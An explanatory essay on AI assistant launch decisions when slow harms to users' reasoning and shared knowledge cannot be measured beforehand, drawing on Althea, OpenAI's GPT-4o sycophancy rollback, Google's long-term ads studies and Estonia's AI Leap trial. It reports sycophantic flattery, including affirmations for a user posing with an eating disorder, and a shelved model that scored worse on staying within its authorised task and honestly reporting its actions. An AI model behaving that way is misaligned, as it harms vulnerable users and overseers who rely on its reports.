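# Deciding whether to launch an AI assistant when its effects on reasoning and shared facts cannot be measured beforehand

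## What diffuse epistemic harms are and why launch tests miss them

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers questions and does tasks in ordinary language. Before releasing a new one, developers send it thousands of requests and score the replies, checking whether the facts are right, whether the model flatters people, and whether it refuses to help make a weapon. These tests catch many problems, but some possible harms are changes in the people who use the product, which tests can't detect before those people have used it.

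Epistemic harm is damage to how people reason or to the knowledge they share. It is diffuse when it is small for each person, slow to appear and spread over many people. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week by early 2026, so an effect too slight for any user to notice could still matter in total.

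### Two forms, and some neighbours

One form is weaker individual reasoning. A person who hands over the work of checking and weighing claims gets less practice at it and may get worse, which is usually called deskilling. This is separate from disempowerment, where people let the assistant judge or decide in their place. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that an assistant could also weaken curiosity, the habit of noticing gaps in one's own knowledge, by answering questions before anyone has asked them.

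The other form is the loss of shared factual ground, meaning the facts and trusted sources that people accept in common even when they disagree about values. Two voters can disagree about whether to raise a tax and still agree on its current rate and where to look it up. Marchal and colleagues suggest that assistants that tailor information to each user could leave people in separate silos, or that machine-written text could contaminate common sources so badly that nobody knows how to settle a factual dispute.

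They also describe benefits of the same technology, such as tutoring people patiently and helping laypeople question a doctor's or lawyer's advice. We can't assume in advance whether the effect will be good or bad, which is a large part of why we want to measure it.

A single wrong answer is easier to deal with than diffuse harm, because someone can copy it, check it and have the developer fix it. Diffuse harm can build up from answers that are all correct. It also differs from acute crises in vulnerable users. Bengio and colleagues cite company data in which about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 490,000 people, showed signs of an emergency such as psychosis or mania. Such crises can also develop slowly. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise models for well-being, reports families' accounts of weeks of growing reliance and lost sleep before anyone called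 for help. But the harm to the one person is large, and a spouse or a doctor can see it. Unlike deliberate disinformation, diffuse harm can occur without anyone intending to deceive, and the user may be satisfied with the answers.

### A verdict on the news every evening

Suppose a user pastes a headline into an assistant each evening and asks whether it is true. The assistant searches, compares sources and replies with a correct verdict and some links. A reviewer who read a year of these replies would pass all 365. But the user has not checked a single story alone in that time, and the replies don't show this habit, which is what matters here. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, warn against inferring from "no sampled answer was unacceptable" that "the product is safe for sustained use".

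*Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment fairly close to this case, though it covers one session rather than a year. The researchers built a fact-checking assistant, also called Althea, and asked American adults to judge news claims. A "verdict" group read Althea's conclusion and its supporting evidence, a "guided" group explored evidence with Althea and reached their own conclusions, and a "news" group read unrelated articles.

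The researchers randomly assigned 640 people to these groups. Random assignment spreads all other differences between people, such as schooling, interest in politics and stubbornness, about evenly across the groups. If the groups' later scores differ by more than chance would produce, the treatment is the likely reason.

Immediately after the session, the verdict group judged 84.0% of claims correctly and the news group 59.1%. To compare such gaps across tests, researchers divide them by the standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of scores within a group. This gap was 1.04 SD, which is very large. It would move a person from the middle of the news group to above about 85% of that group, while an effect of 0.1 SD would move the same person above only about 54%.

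Ten days later, the participants judged five new claims without Althea. The verdict group scored 60.8% and the news group 61.4%, so the earlier advantage of one standard deviation did not carry over to new claims. Even on claims that people had already worked through after seeing Althea's verdict, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 57.5%.

A further 321 people searched the web for themselves, and they scored 77.1% on the new claims. This is weak evidence that doing one's own checking builds skill, because the researchers recruited this group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and only 45.8% of its members returned for the second session, against 67% to 75% in the other groups. Those who returned may have been the ones who enjoy checking things. The verdict group did no worse than the news group. One session taught nothing lasting about how to check a claim, and the study could not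 test whether a year of such sessions would leave people less able to do so than before.

The experiment separates kinds of measurement that arguments about launches tend to confuse. Althea beat three other systems on a standard set of real-world claims. That is an output measure, which scores what the model says, and a developer can take it before launch. The 60.8% is an outcome measure, which scores what has changed in the users (or, in other studies, in society) and requires time and real use. A proxy is something measurable now that people use to predict an outcome they cannot yet measure. Althea's good benchmark result and users' excellent scores while using the tool were both poor proxies for what people could do without it.

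Proxies also shape the product itself, because developers commonly train assistants on human ratings of single replies, which teaches the model to produce what people prefer on the spot. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, a paper from Google, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) doubt that this preference is a reliable guide to what benefits people over time. They point to social media recommendation systems, which platforms first optimized for clicks. When platforms saw that clicks were a bad guide to users' longer-term interests, many switched to "long-term value", which in practice usually meant whether people kept coming back. Compulsive users also keep coming back, so the new proxy still didn't measure well-being.

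### Four obstacles to measuring the outcome before launch

The most obvious obstacle is time. Habits form and skills fade over months, and a developer that waited a year for results might well have already replaced the model it was studying. Denton and colleagues observe that long-run evidence generally arrives after development is over and rarely affects how developers build the next model.

The effect on each person may be so small that it is hard to detect even after it has had time to develop. A standard rule of thumb puts the number of people needed in each of two groups at about 16 divided by the square of the effect in SDs. An effect the size of Althea's immediate one would require about 15 people per group, while a loss of 0.05 SD would require 6,400, before allowing for dropouts. A loss this small can still matter when it affects many people. As an illustration, if reasoning scores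 followed the usual bell curve and all 700 million weekly users slipped by 0.05 SD, about two million more people would fall below a fixed low mark that about 2% missed to begin with.

None of those two million people would have much reason to blame the assistant. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who becomes more isolated while using an assistant. The assistant may be a cause of the isolation, a response to it, or both. The developer is better placed to tell because it can look at patterns across all its users, and *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that it therefore has a duty to look. The same paper concedes that watching people closely enough to detect such harm gives a company more power over them.

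Some of the harm may be collective rather than individual. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, built a mathematical model of how this could happen. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as what a bond is, and knowledge of one's own situation, such as how much risk one can bear. A person who studies before investing gains both at once and adds a little general knowledge to the common stock that everybody draws on. People do not count this benefit to others when they decide how hard to study.

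Now suppose an assistant gives accurate advice fitted to each person's situation. People gain less from studying, so they do less of it and add less to the shared stock of general knowledge. At first, each person still makes better decisions than before. But as the stock shrinks, effort becomes even less rewarding, and people cut back again. If people reduce their effort sharply enough and the advice is accurate enough, the stock falls to zero. An output measure would show steady improvement throughout this decline. In general, the model has a best level of accuracy, beyond which a more accurate assistant leaves society worse off.

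An ordinary trial would also miss this harm. Suppose researchers gave the assistant to half the people in a town and compared them with the rest. The users would make better decisions, but both groups would draw on the same shrinking stock of shared knowledge, so comparing them would not reveal the loss. Researchers call a treatment's effect on untreated people a spillover.

This conclusion is theoretical and depends on the model's assumptions. A reply, *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), stresses that collapse follows only if people cut their effort sharply. Professional norms or curiosity may sustain that effort. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if AI systems can generate some new knowledge without human effort, the stock of knowledge shrinks but does not vanish. As evidence of the mechanism, they cite falling activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers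 answer each other's questions, and less reading and writing of Wikipedia articles in areas that ChatGPT covers well. These declines fit the model, but the number of posts is a proxy for knowledge, and a question that an assistant can answer perfectly may not have needed a public thread.

The last obstacle is that nobody has settled which changes count as harm. If the person who checks the news each evening stops verifying headlines because a reliable assistant does it better, that could be a lost skill or a sensible division of labour. People already rely on doctors and journalists for things they cannot check themselves. Li and colleagues point out that advice is often meant to change people, so a study has to specify which change would count as adverse, and why.

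Effects on shared facts are even harder to measure. Marchal and colleagues worry that assistants will enclose people in separate silos, but also that assistants trained on overlapping data will make everyone's knowledge alike. The first would reduce agreement and the second would increase it, so in a survey that only counted how many facts people agree on, the second danger would look like an improvement.

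### The tests that do exist

Developers can already test for some of this. There are tests of accuracy and flattery, and *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether assistants support their users' agency, meaning people's capacity to shape their own future by acting. It covers six behaviours, with 500 simulated requests for each. In one request that tests for encouraging learning, a simulated student wants to be guided towards understanding a statistic without being told the answer. A second AI model marks the assistant's reply, taking points off if the reply gives away the solution or asks no guiding questions. The 25 assistants tested averaged 33.5% on encouraging learning.

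The test detects changes that any developer should want to know about before launch. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on keeping social boundaries, which includes declining to act as the user's romantic partner, and the Claude 4 models that followed scored between 12% and 24%.

But these scores describe the assistant's replies, not their effects on people. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against treating them as an objective measure of agency or a number to maximise, and they propose randomised trials to find out how the behaviours affect people. The test requests are also single messages from invented users, while the harm in question develops over months of real use.

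The Althea experiment includes a small test of this link. The researchers designed the guided version to be strong on encouraging learning, a quality taken from HumanAgencyBench, and rated the plain verdict version low on it. If that quality predicted the outcome, the guided group should have done better on the unseen claims. It scored 58.7%, against 60.8% for the verdict group, a difference well within chance. The researchers assigned people to these two groups at random, so this comparison is much more reliable than the one with people who searched for themselves.

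Evidence from one session and a ten-day gap is too limited to discard the proxy, but it is enough to shift the burden of proof. Someone who wants to base a launch decision on a test of this kind should first show that it predicts the outcome, for instance by randomly assigning people to assistants with high and low scores and testing them unaided some months later. Until then, a good score supports only a claim about the assistant's answers. Li and colleagues would ask for more evidence for a persistent personal adviser than for a tool that does one narrow task, which seems right, but they do not conclude that developers must prove long-term safety before any release.

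### Early ignorance, late entrenchment

The best-known statement of this dilemma comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its social effects to justify doing so. In a passage that Genus and Stirling (2018) quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling add that readers tend to remember the dilemma and forget his remedies. Collingridge wanted decision-makers to keep several options open, prefer technologies that tolerate mistakes, and make choices they could reverse if they discovered an error.

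The dilemma is more disabling in some cases than in others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews some forty years of experience and finds that regulators often coped, particularly when a new product did harm in a familiar way. For example, regulators can know what a new engine's exhaust does to lungs without understanding the engine. The article finds control much harder when the risk depends on how people and institutions respond to an innovation, or when the technology's capabilities are broad and poorly defined, and both are true of an AI assistant.

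Assistants are easier to control than engines in one respect, because a company can replace a model on its own servers overnight. The model's effects on the people and institutions around it are harder to reverse. Withdrawing the model does not teach a pupil who never learned to check a source, or bring readers back to a reference site that closed.

Bengio and colleagues review the evidence in a section on risks to human autonomy, drawing on more than 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. They describe autonomy as a capacity for self-rule, which is broader than reasoning, but their concerns overlap heavily with the ones here: declining cognitive skills, too much trust in automated answers, and the quality of the information people receive. They report that there is no agreed definition of autonomy in people's interactions with AI, that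 independent researchers have little access to records of real use, and that few studies follow people long enough to see cumulative effects. They call the possibility of damage building up across a whole society highly speculative and say that methods to detect it are lacking.

That last finding shows neither that the harm is happening nor that it is absent, because nobody has an instrument that would have detected it. Bengio and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma, in which governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. They also note that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, so the missing studies are unlikely to appear unprompted.

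### Three ways to gather evidence from real use

In a staged rollout, a developer releases a product to a growing share of users and decides at each step whether to continue, pause or withdraw it. This limits the damage from effects that show quickly, but a rollout lasting days cannot reveal a habit that takes a year to form. OpenAI missed even the model's flattery while rolling out an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

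A longitudinal user study measures the same people repeatedly over weeks, months or years. It can measure the outcome itself, especially when researchers randomly assign AI use and finish with a removal test of how people perform without the AI they are used to.

Post-market surveillance is the systematic collection of evidence about a product's harms after its general release. Regulators do this with medicines. Waiting for complaints will miss harms that the people affected cannot notice. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) recommends using population surveys and data from companies when a harm is too diffuse or too private for people to report.

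## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a staged rollout that missed flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that its replies pleased users at the expense of honesty. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update the following week. It published a brief explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

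### How a staged rollout works

A staged rollout begins by splitting accounts at random. Typically, the developer's software runs each account's ID through a formula that returns a number from 0 to 99 with no visible pattern. Accounts with a 0 get the new version, and the rest keep the old one. The formula always returns the same number for a given ID, so nobody switches back and forth. Developers call this comparison an A/B test, with A for the old version and B for the new. Because the split is random, a clear difference between the groups is probably due to the new version.

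The developer expands the release in steps, for example to 5% of users, then 25%, then everyone. At each step it checks metrics such as crashes, user ratings and how often people come back, and continues if they look good. A careful developer also writes a stopping rule beforehand, such as pausing if thumbs-down ratings rise by a tenth. To roll back, it sends requests to the old version again.

A staged rollout works well for catching a fault that quickly affects something the developer already measures. It is too short to catch slow effects, and it also ends the comparison, because once everyone has the new version, no group is left on the old one.

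### Four checks and a launch

OpenAI reviewed the update in four ways before the rollout. It started with offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test conversations covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The company treats these scores as a proxy for how useful the model will be to users. The scores generally looked good, including those for behaviour.

Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

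The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and the model's answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also had some tests for deception and hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), but used them mainly to track progress. None of its launch checks tested for sycophancy.

Finally, a small share of users tried the update in an A/B test. OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies they preferred, and how they used the model. These users seemed to like the new model.

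OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores and happy test users because a few testers had vague misgivings. It launched the update, and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

That seems right about this launch, but it is hard to generalize. People who spend long enough with any new model will probably find something slightly off, and OpenAI doesn't say how often such hunches came before updates that turned out fine. The lack of a test for sycophancy is a clearer failure. OpenAI's Model Spec, its written standard for how models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance,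 but none of this work had become a check that an update had to pass.

OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days after the rollout, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users and would reach paying users later that day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

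### Why approval pointed the wrong way

User ratings probably helped cause the problem and later hide it. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies to sample requests, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often identifies a real mistake, but people also tend to favor replies that agree with them.

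OpenAI's early assessment was that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the flattery worse in some cases. These causes are plausible, but OpenAI reports no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so we don't know how much of the shift it caused.

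OpenAI then judged the update partly by the same kind of rating in the A/B test. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings tends to do well on a test that counts them, whether or not it has improved in other ways. The test accurately measured what users liked, but OpenAI took it as a measure of what was good for them.

Usage figures are even harder to interpret when the harm is to people's reasoning and is spread across many users. Someone who asks an assistant about the news every evening will return often if it is useful, and perhaps more often if they are losing the ability to check a story alone. A rule to stop the rollout if usage falls would not be triggered in either case. Ratings can mislead in a similar way, and not only for this update. Anthropic's audit of 1.5 million conversations found higher approval for those that may distort people's judgement.

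In its first account of the update, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery, which people may tire of. It would help less with the loss of a skill, because people who can no longer check a source themselves may be satisfied for years if their assistant does it well.

### Flattery was easy to see

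Users noticed the problem within days. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of the model praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells one case in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

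Anyone who reads that exchange can see what is wrong with it. People could post such replies online, others could try to reproduce them, and OpenAI's staff could recognise the fault without following any user over time. Critics would have nothing comparable to post if an assistant gave correct verdicts on the news for a year. If the April update had slightly weakened people's habit of checking things without also flattering them, the two days of monitoring would most likely have ended with good figures and no rollback.

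Sycophancy was relatively easy to detect in a staged rollout, yet OpenAI recognised it only after the update had reached everyone. Better launch tests could have caught it, as the company later showed, but detecting slow effects requires a different kind of experiment.

### How Google measured a slow change in its users

Google dealt with a similar problem in its search advertising. People who see many poor ads gradually learn to ignore all ads, which the company's researchers call ads blindness. They can also learn to pay more attention if the ads are good. A short A/B test might well show that more ads bring in more money, because it ends before people have learned to ignore them.

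Running the test for longer is not enough, as Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. Suppose group A sees the usual page and group B sees extra advertisements. On day t, the gap between their click rates has two parts:

gap(t) = P(t) + L(t)

P(t) is the immediate effect of having a different page that day, and L(t) is what users have learned from all the days before. L is usually much smaller than P, so a modest change in P can hide L completely. P varies with the season and with other changes to the system, and the researchers found it basically impossible to correct for this variation with statistical models.

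They solved this by adding a "post-period", in which both groups get the same page after months of different treatment. P is then zero, so any remaining gap must come from what people learned. Showing both groups identical pages before the experiment also checks that they were alike to begin with.

The drawback is that nobody learns anything until the treatment is over. To follow the change as it happened, the researchers added another group. Every day, they drew a fresh random sample from a large pool of users who almost always saw the usual page, and they showed this sample the extra advertisements for that day only. They compared it with the group that had seen the extra advertisements all along. Both groups had the same page that day, so the gap between them was again L(t), and the researchers could plot it daily. (Strictly, they assigned cookies, the small files that identify a browser,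 and not people.)

Across ten different changes to the system, the learned effect grew quickly at first and then levelled off. A single type of curve fitted all ten reasonably well:

L(t) ≈ L(final) × (1 − e^(−kt))

Here k is the speed of learning, which was about the same for every change. Once researchers know k, they can estimate the final effect from early measurements.

In 2011, because of these results, Google changed the auction that decides which advertisements appear, giving more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. The results also led it to halve, approximately, the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut was good for both users and the business.

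The experiments also gave Google a tested proxy. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) describes a model that predicts the long-term effect from things the company can measure quickly, chiefly ad relevance and landing page quality. Google could trust these quick measures because it had already compared them with the long-term outcome. Still, the evidence was thin for a company of that size. Each data point was a study of about three months, and the researchers found the effects of layout changes much harder to predict than those of changes in ad quality.

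### The same design for an assistant

A developer could copy most of this. Suppose its assistant now answers questions about a news story by showing the sources and asking what the user makes of them, and the developer wants it to open every such answer with a verdict instead. The developer could give the change to 99% of users and keep the other 1%, chosen at random, on the current behaviour for a year. This 1% is called a holdout group, and it lets the developer compare users with and without the change after the rollout.

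At the end of the year, the developer would invite random samples from both groups to judge new headlines without an assistant. This would be a post-period in Google's sense, because both groups would face the same task under the same conditions. It would also be a removal test and would measure the outcome outside the product, where neither ratings nor usage could distort it.

A large developer has enough users for this. One per cent of 500 million users is five million people. Even if only one in fifty invited users finished the test, inviting 320,000 per group would give each group the 6,400 people needed to detect a loss of 0.05 SD.

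The developer could also use Google's method of daily samples. Each day, it would give the verdict-first behaviour to a new sample of holdout users, for that day only, and compare how often they and long-term users of the behaviour opened the sources. A widening gap would be an early warning that habits had changed. The gap would still be a proxy, since a person who opens fewer links has not necessarily become worse at reasoning.

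The harder problems are in interpreting the comparison. The people who finish the test may be unusual, and if a year of the assistant's verdicts makes people less willing to take a test without help, the worst affected will be missing from the results. Some holdout users will get verdicts from a competitor's assistant, which shrinks the measured difference. Spillover would also hide any damage to common sources, because both groups use them.

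A holdout group also shows only how one version differs from another. If all versions of an assistant weaken reasoning to about the same degree, each update will look harmless compared with the last. To measure the effect of using an assistant at all, some people would have to go without one, which a company can't easily arrange for a product already on sale everywhere. It can instead withhold a specific behaviour, such as giving the verdict first, from one group and keep the same groups across successive models, so that the study continues when a model is replaced.

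Google had an incentive that assistant developers may lack, because every user who learned to ignore advertisements cost it money. Its server logs also recorded this outcome automatically. An assistant developer's logs do not show when a user has become slightly worse at reasoning without the assistant, and that user may well be more profitable.

### What OpenAI changed

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch. It said it would act on proxies or qualitative signals even when A/B tests looked good. If the company keeps to this, a tester's sense that something is wrong can be enough to block a launch. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch reviews and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release.

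OpenAI had sycophancy tests within months. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report released with the model in August, gives a sycophancy score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, the company graded a random sample of real replies and found that sycophancy had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. The April test had lacked this measurement. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, and a model can learn to satisfy a grader without changing much else, so the result from real traffic is more persuasive than the test scores.

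OpenAI took longer to develop a test for emotional reliance, meaning an unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. It had one by October, when it published an *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In a retrospective run, only 50.7% of replies from August's default model complied with company policy, against 97.6% for the version that replaced it on 3 October. OpenAI built the test from deliberately difficult cases, so neither figure describes ordinary use. Still, the August model had been in public use for seven weeks before it was replaced, and nobody could have known at its launch how badly it would score.

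From then on the test was part of the review before launch. In that test, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), both new models did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the ones they replaced. In A/B tests, the Thinking model did better than its predecessor, while the Instant model seemed to do worse, though with low statistical confidence. OpenAI released both and said it would investigate further.

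Small A/B tests generally give low confidence about bad replies of this kind because such replies are rare. By the usual rule of thumb, a developer needs about 24,000 replies per group to detect a rise from one bad reply in 1,000 to two. To detect a 10% rise from the same starting rate, it needs about 1.7 million per group.

Releasing GPT-5.1 Instant was defensible, since the decline was small and the model still did better than the August one. But the system card does not give a score at which OpenAI would have held the model back. A trigger is a result, specified in advance, that requires a developer to pause, change or withdraw a product. A promise to take proxies seriously is weaker than a trigger, because the company decides how serious a result is after seeing it.

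The tests have improved since. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes long conversations with simulated users who react to what the model writes. OpenAI grades every reply, not only the last, which can expose problems that emerge over a long exchange. The model did somewhat worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, but the difference could be due to chance, and online tests found no increase in bad replies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds a separate emotional-reliance test for users under 18, on which the model did better than its predecessor. All of these tests still measure the model's output, and simulated users cannot show whether using the model weakens people's reasoning.

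OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in phases, starting with businesses, because of the model's hacking ability, as Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports. Releasing it to businesses first gave them time to fix their vulnerabilities. It would help little in measuring effects on users, because businesses differ from the general public in too many ways for a meaningful comparison.

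OpenAI most clearly used its power to block a launch on 28 September 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had been due in October, and *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026) reports that it was expected to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's coding tool. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it reported its own actions honestly.

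Deception was among the blocking concerns OpenAI listed after the GPT-4o episode, so the company has shown that it will cancel a major release over a model's behaviour. Because it based that decision on test scores, however, we can infer little about what it would do with a model that scored well but made its testers uneasy, as the GPT-4o update did in April 2025.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it. The objection is stronger for diffuse harm. Withholding a deceptive model also protects a company's own customers and reputation, but the company has much less to gain from withholding a popular assistant that might slowly weaken people's reasoning.

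OpenAI has held back one product partly because it lacked evidence about the product's effects. In March 2026 it indefinitely halted work on a sexually explicit version of ChatGPT, saying that it first wanted long-term research on how intimate conversations with AI affect users and society. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, gives the lack of hard data on those effects as a particular concern. But Newser calls the project a "side quest", and OpenAI would give up far more by applying the same standard to its main assistant.

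## Estonia's school programme: a rollout designed to measure learning

Estonia is trying to measure how months of using a version of ChatGPT affect students, whereas OpenAI's launch tests score what ChatGPT writes. Estonia's AI Leap programme (TI-Hüpe in Estonian) gives upper secondary schools a modified ChatGPT, trains their teachers to use AI, and includes a randomised trial of the app's effect on learning. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, the programme's first-year budget was €4 million, half from the education ministry and half from private partners. The name recalls Tiger Leap, which put computers and internet access into every Estonian school in the 1990s.

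### A chatbot that asks questions before it helps

If a student asks the ordinary ChatGPT for an essay about Greek gods, it writes one. The Estonian app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time, then tries to guide the student to write it. It keeps its answers short and replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons.

OpenAI built the app with researchers at the University of Tartu. The programme keeps testing it against 19 criteria from Estonian educational psychologists, such as whether it helps students plan, prompts them to catch their own mistakes and suggests ways to practise in a new setting. These criteria measure the app's output, much like HumanAgencyBench's score for encouraging learning. In the Althea experiment, encouraging learning brought users no lasting gain.

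Teachers got premium versions of ChatGPT and Gemini from August 2025, along with training. About 900 students tried the learning app between October and December, and they liked that it asked questions. Schools had no legal basis for using AI apps in formal teaching until the law changed that December, so the national release to grades 10 and 11 came in late January 2026. By March, 7,700 students had activated accounts, and just under half of them used the app each week.

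Uptake then fell short of the targets. Slides by Visak (2026), who heads the foundation that runs AI Leap, show that 12,417 of 19,674 invited students had opened an account as of May, about 63% against a target of 80%. Only 5,705 students, or 29% of those invited, used the app that month.

The foundation also surveyed 182 students, who rated their overall satisfaction with the app at 3.07, against a target of 4.2. Some praised it for never giving the answer away, while others complained that it asked too many questions and that ordinary ChatGPT was better. The scores are rough because there were so few respondents, but the complaint is believable. The Innovator's *Focus On AI* quotes Sinitamm, who oversees technology at one Estonian school, about its students: "Most of them want to use the programs they already use."

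Access also varied in practice. *Tehisaru* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, draws on 33 interviews in five schools between February and April. The gap between schools surprised the interviewer most, since people in some of them did not even know how to create an account.

### What is public about the trial

The University of Tartu runs the trial with Stanford University and OpenAI. The researchers combine standardised tests with students' chat logs, and they track motivation, persistence, learning strategies and self-regulation. *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, describes a trial of nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 "over several months". Visak's slides from August give the number as more than 9,000. The larger number may be all the students who were eligible.

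No results had appeared by early December 2026. Apolitical expected findings that year, but Visak's timetable puts interim results and a second cycle of the study in the 2026/27 school year, and the main results in 2027/28.

OpenAI, Apolitical and Visak do not specify whether the researchers randomised students, classes or whole schools, or what the comparison group uses. The comparison group is unclear because the app became available to all students in the two grades at about the same time. Perhaps some schools started a little later, in which case the trial measures the effect of getting the app earlier. Perhaps everyone has the app and the researchers vary how it behaves, which would show whether it helps for the app to ask more questions, but not whether the app itself helps. Or the researchers may have encouraged a random half of the students to use the app, in which case the trial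 would measure the effect of any extra use that resulted. Until the design is public, it is too early to call this a test of whether AI harms learning.

The foundation hopes to improve more than test scores. Slides by Visak (2025) list better subject knowledge, better self-management and fewer dropouts. The number of dropouts is a useful measure because schools record it anyway and it doesn't depend on grading by a chatbot.

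### OpenAI's measurement suite

OpenAI began with a smaller trial of study mode, a ChatGPT setting that guides students and checks their understanding. It randomly assigned more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics to three groups. One group studied with ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries switched off. The other two used slightly different versions of study mode in nominally 40-minute sessions before each exam.

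OpenAI compared all students offered study mode, however much they used it, with the control group. This intention-to-treat comparison prevents keen students from making the tool look more effective than it is. In microeconomics, the students offered study mode scored about 15% higher than the control group. In neuroscience, the two groups' results were indistinguishable, and technical problems had cut into the study time of those offered study mode.

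With three groups of about 100, such a trial can reliably detect only effects of about a third of a standard deviation or larger, so the neuroscience trial could have missed a moderate benefit or harm. The microeconomics result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the guiding style was responsible, since no group used ordinary ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that gains matter only if they last.

It then developed the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite with the University of Tartu and Stanford's SCALE Initiative. The suite has five parts, and only the last directly tests students' abilities.

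System instructions are written directions that adapt the model's behaviour to a particular way of teaching. They are part of the treatment and do not measure its effects.

Learning interaction classifiers search de-identified chats for "learning moments" and label features such as engagement and error correction. Learning quality graders then score each moment on whether the student achieved the objective and whether the exchange followed good teaching principles. A developer could use both to find where the app just gives the student the answer. But the classifiers and graders can't show whether the student could solve the next problem alone, because a student can achieve an objective with a lot of help.

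Longitudinal learning graders track each student's chats over time for changes in engagement, persistence and the use of strategies such as planning. This comes closer to measuring slow harm, but it does not separate a change in users' habits from their response to a changed product, as Google's advertising researchers took care to do. If students explain their reasoning more often in May than in February, they may have acquired the habit, or a revised app may be asking them to do it more. The graders also miss students who go back to ordinary ChatGPT, who may be the ones most inclined to skip the thinking.

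The standardised measures are third-party tests of abilities such as critical thinking, creativity and memory. Students take them through ChatGPT before, during and after their period of access. These are outcome measures, and with a proper comparison group they could reveal a loss. OpenAI doesn't specify whether students can get help from the chatbot during the tests, which matters a lot. If they can't, the final round is a removal test. Schools can also contribute exam scores, classroom observations and attendance records. Exam scores would be the most valuable, since students normally sit exams without AI.

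### How small an effect the trial could detect

Suppose researchers randomly assign N students one by one, half to each group. Rearranging the usual rule of thumb for group sizes gives the smallest effect they can reliably detect, in SDs:

smallest effect ≈ 2.8 × √(4/N)

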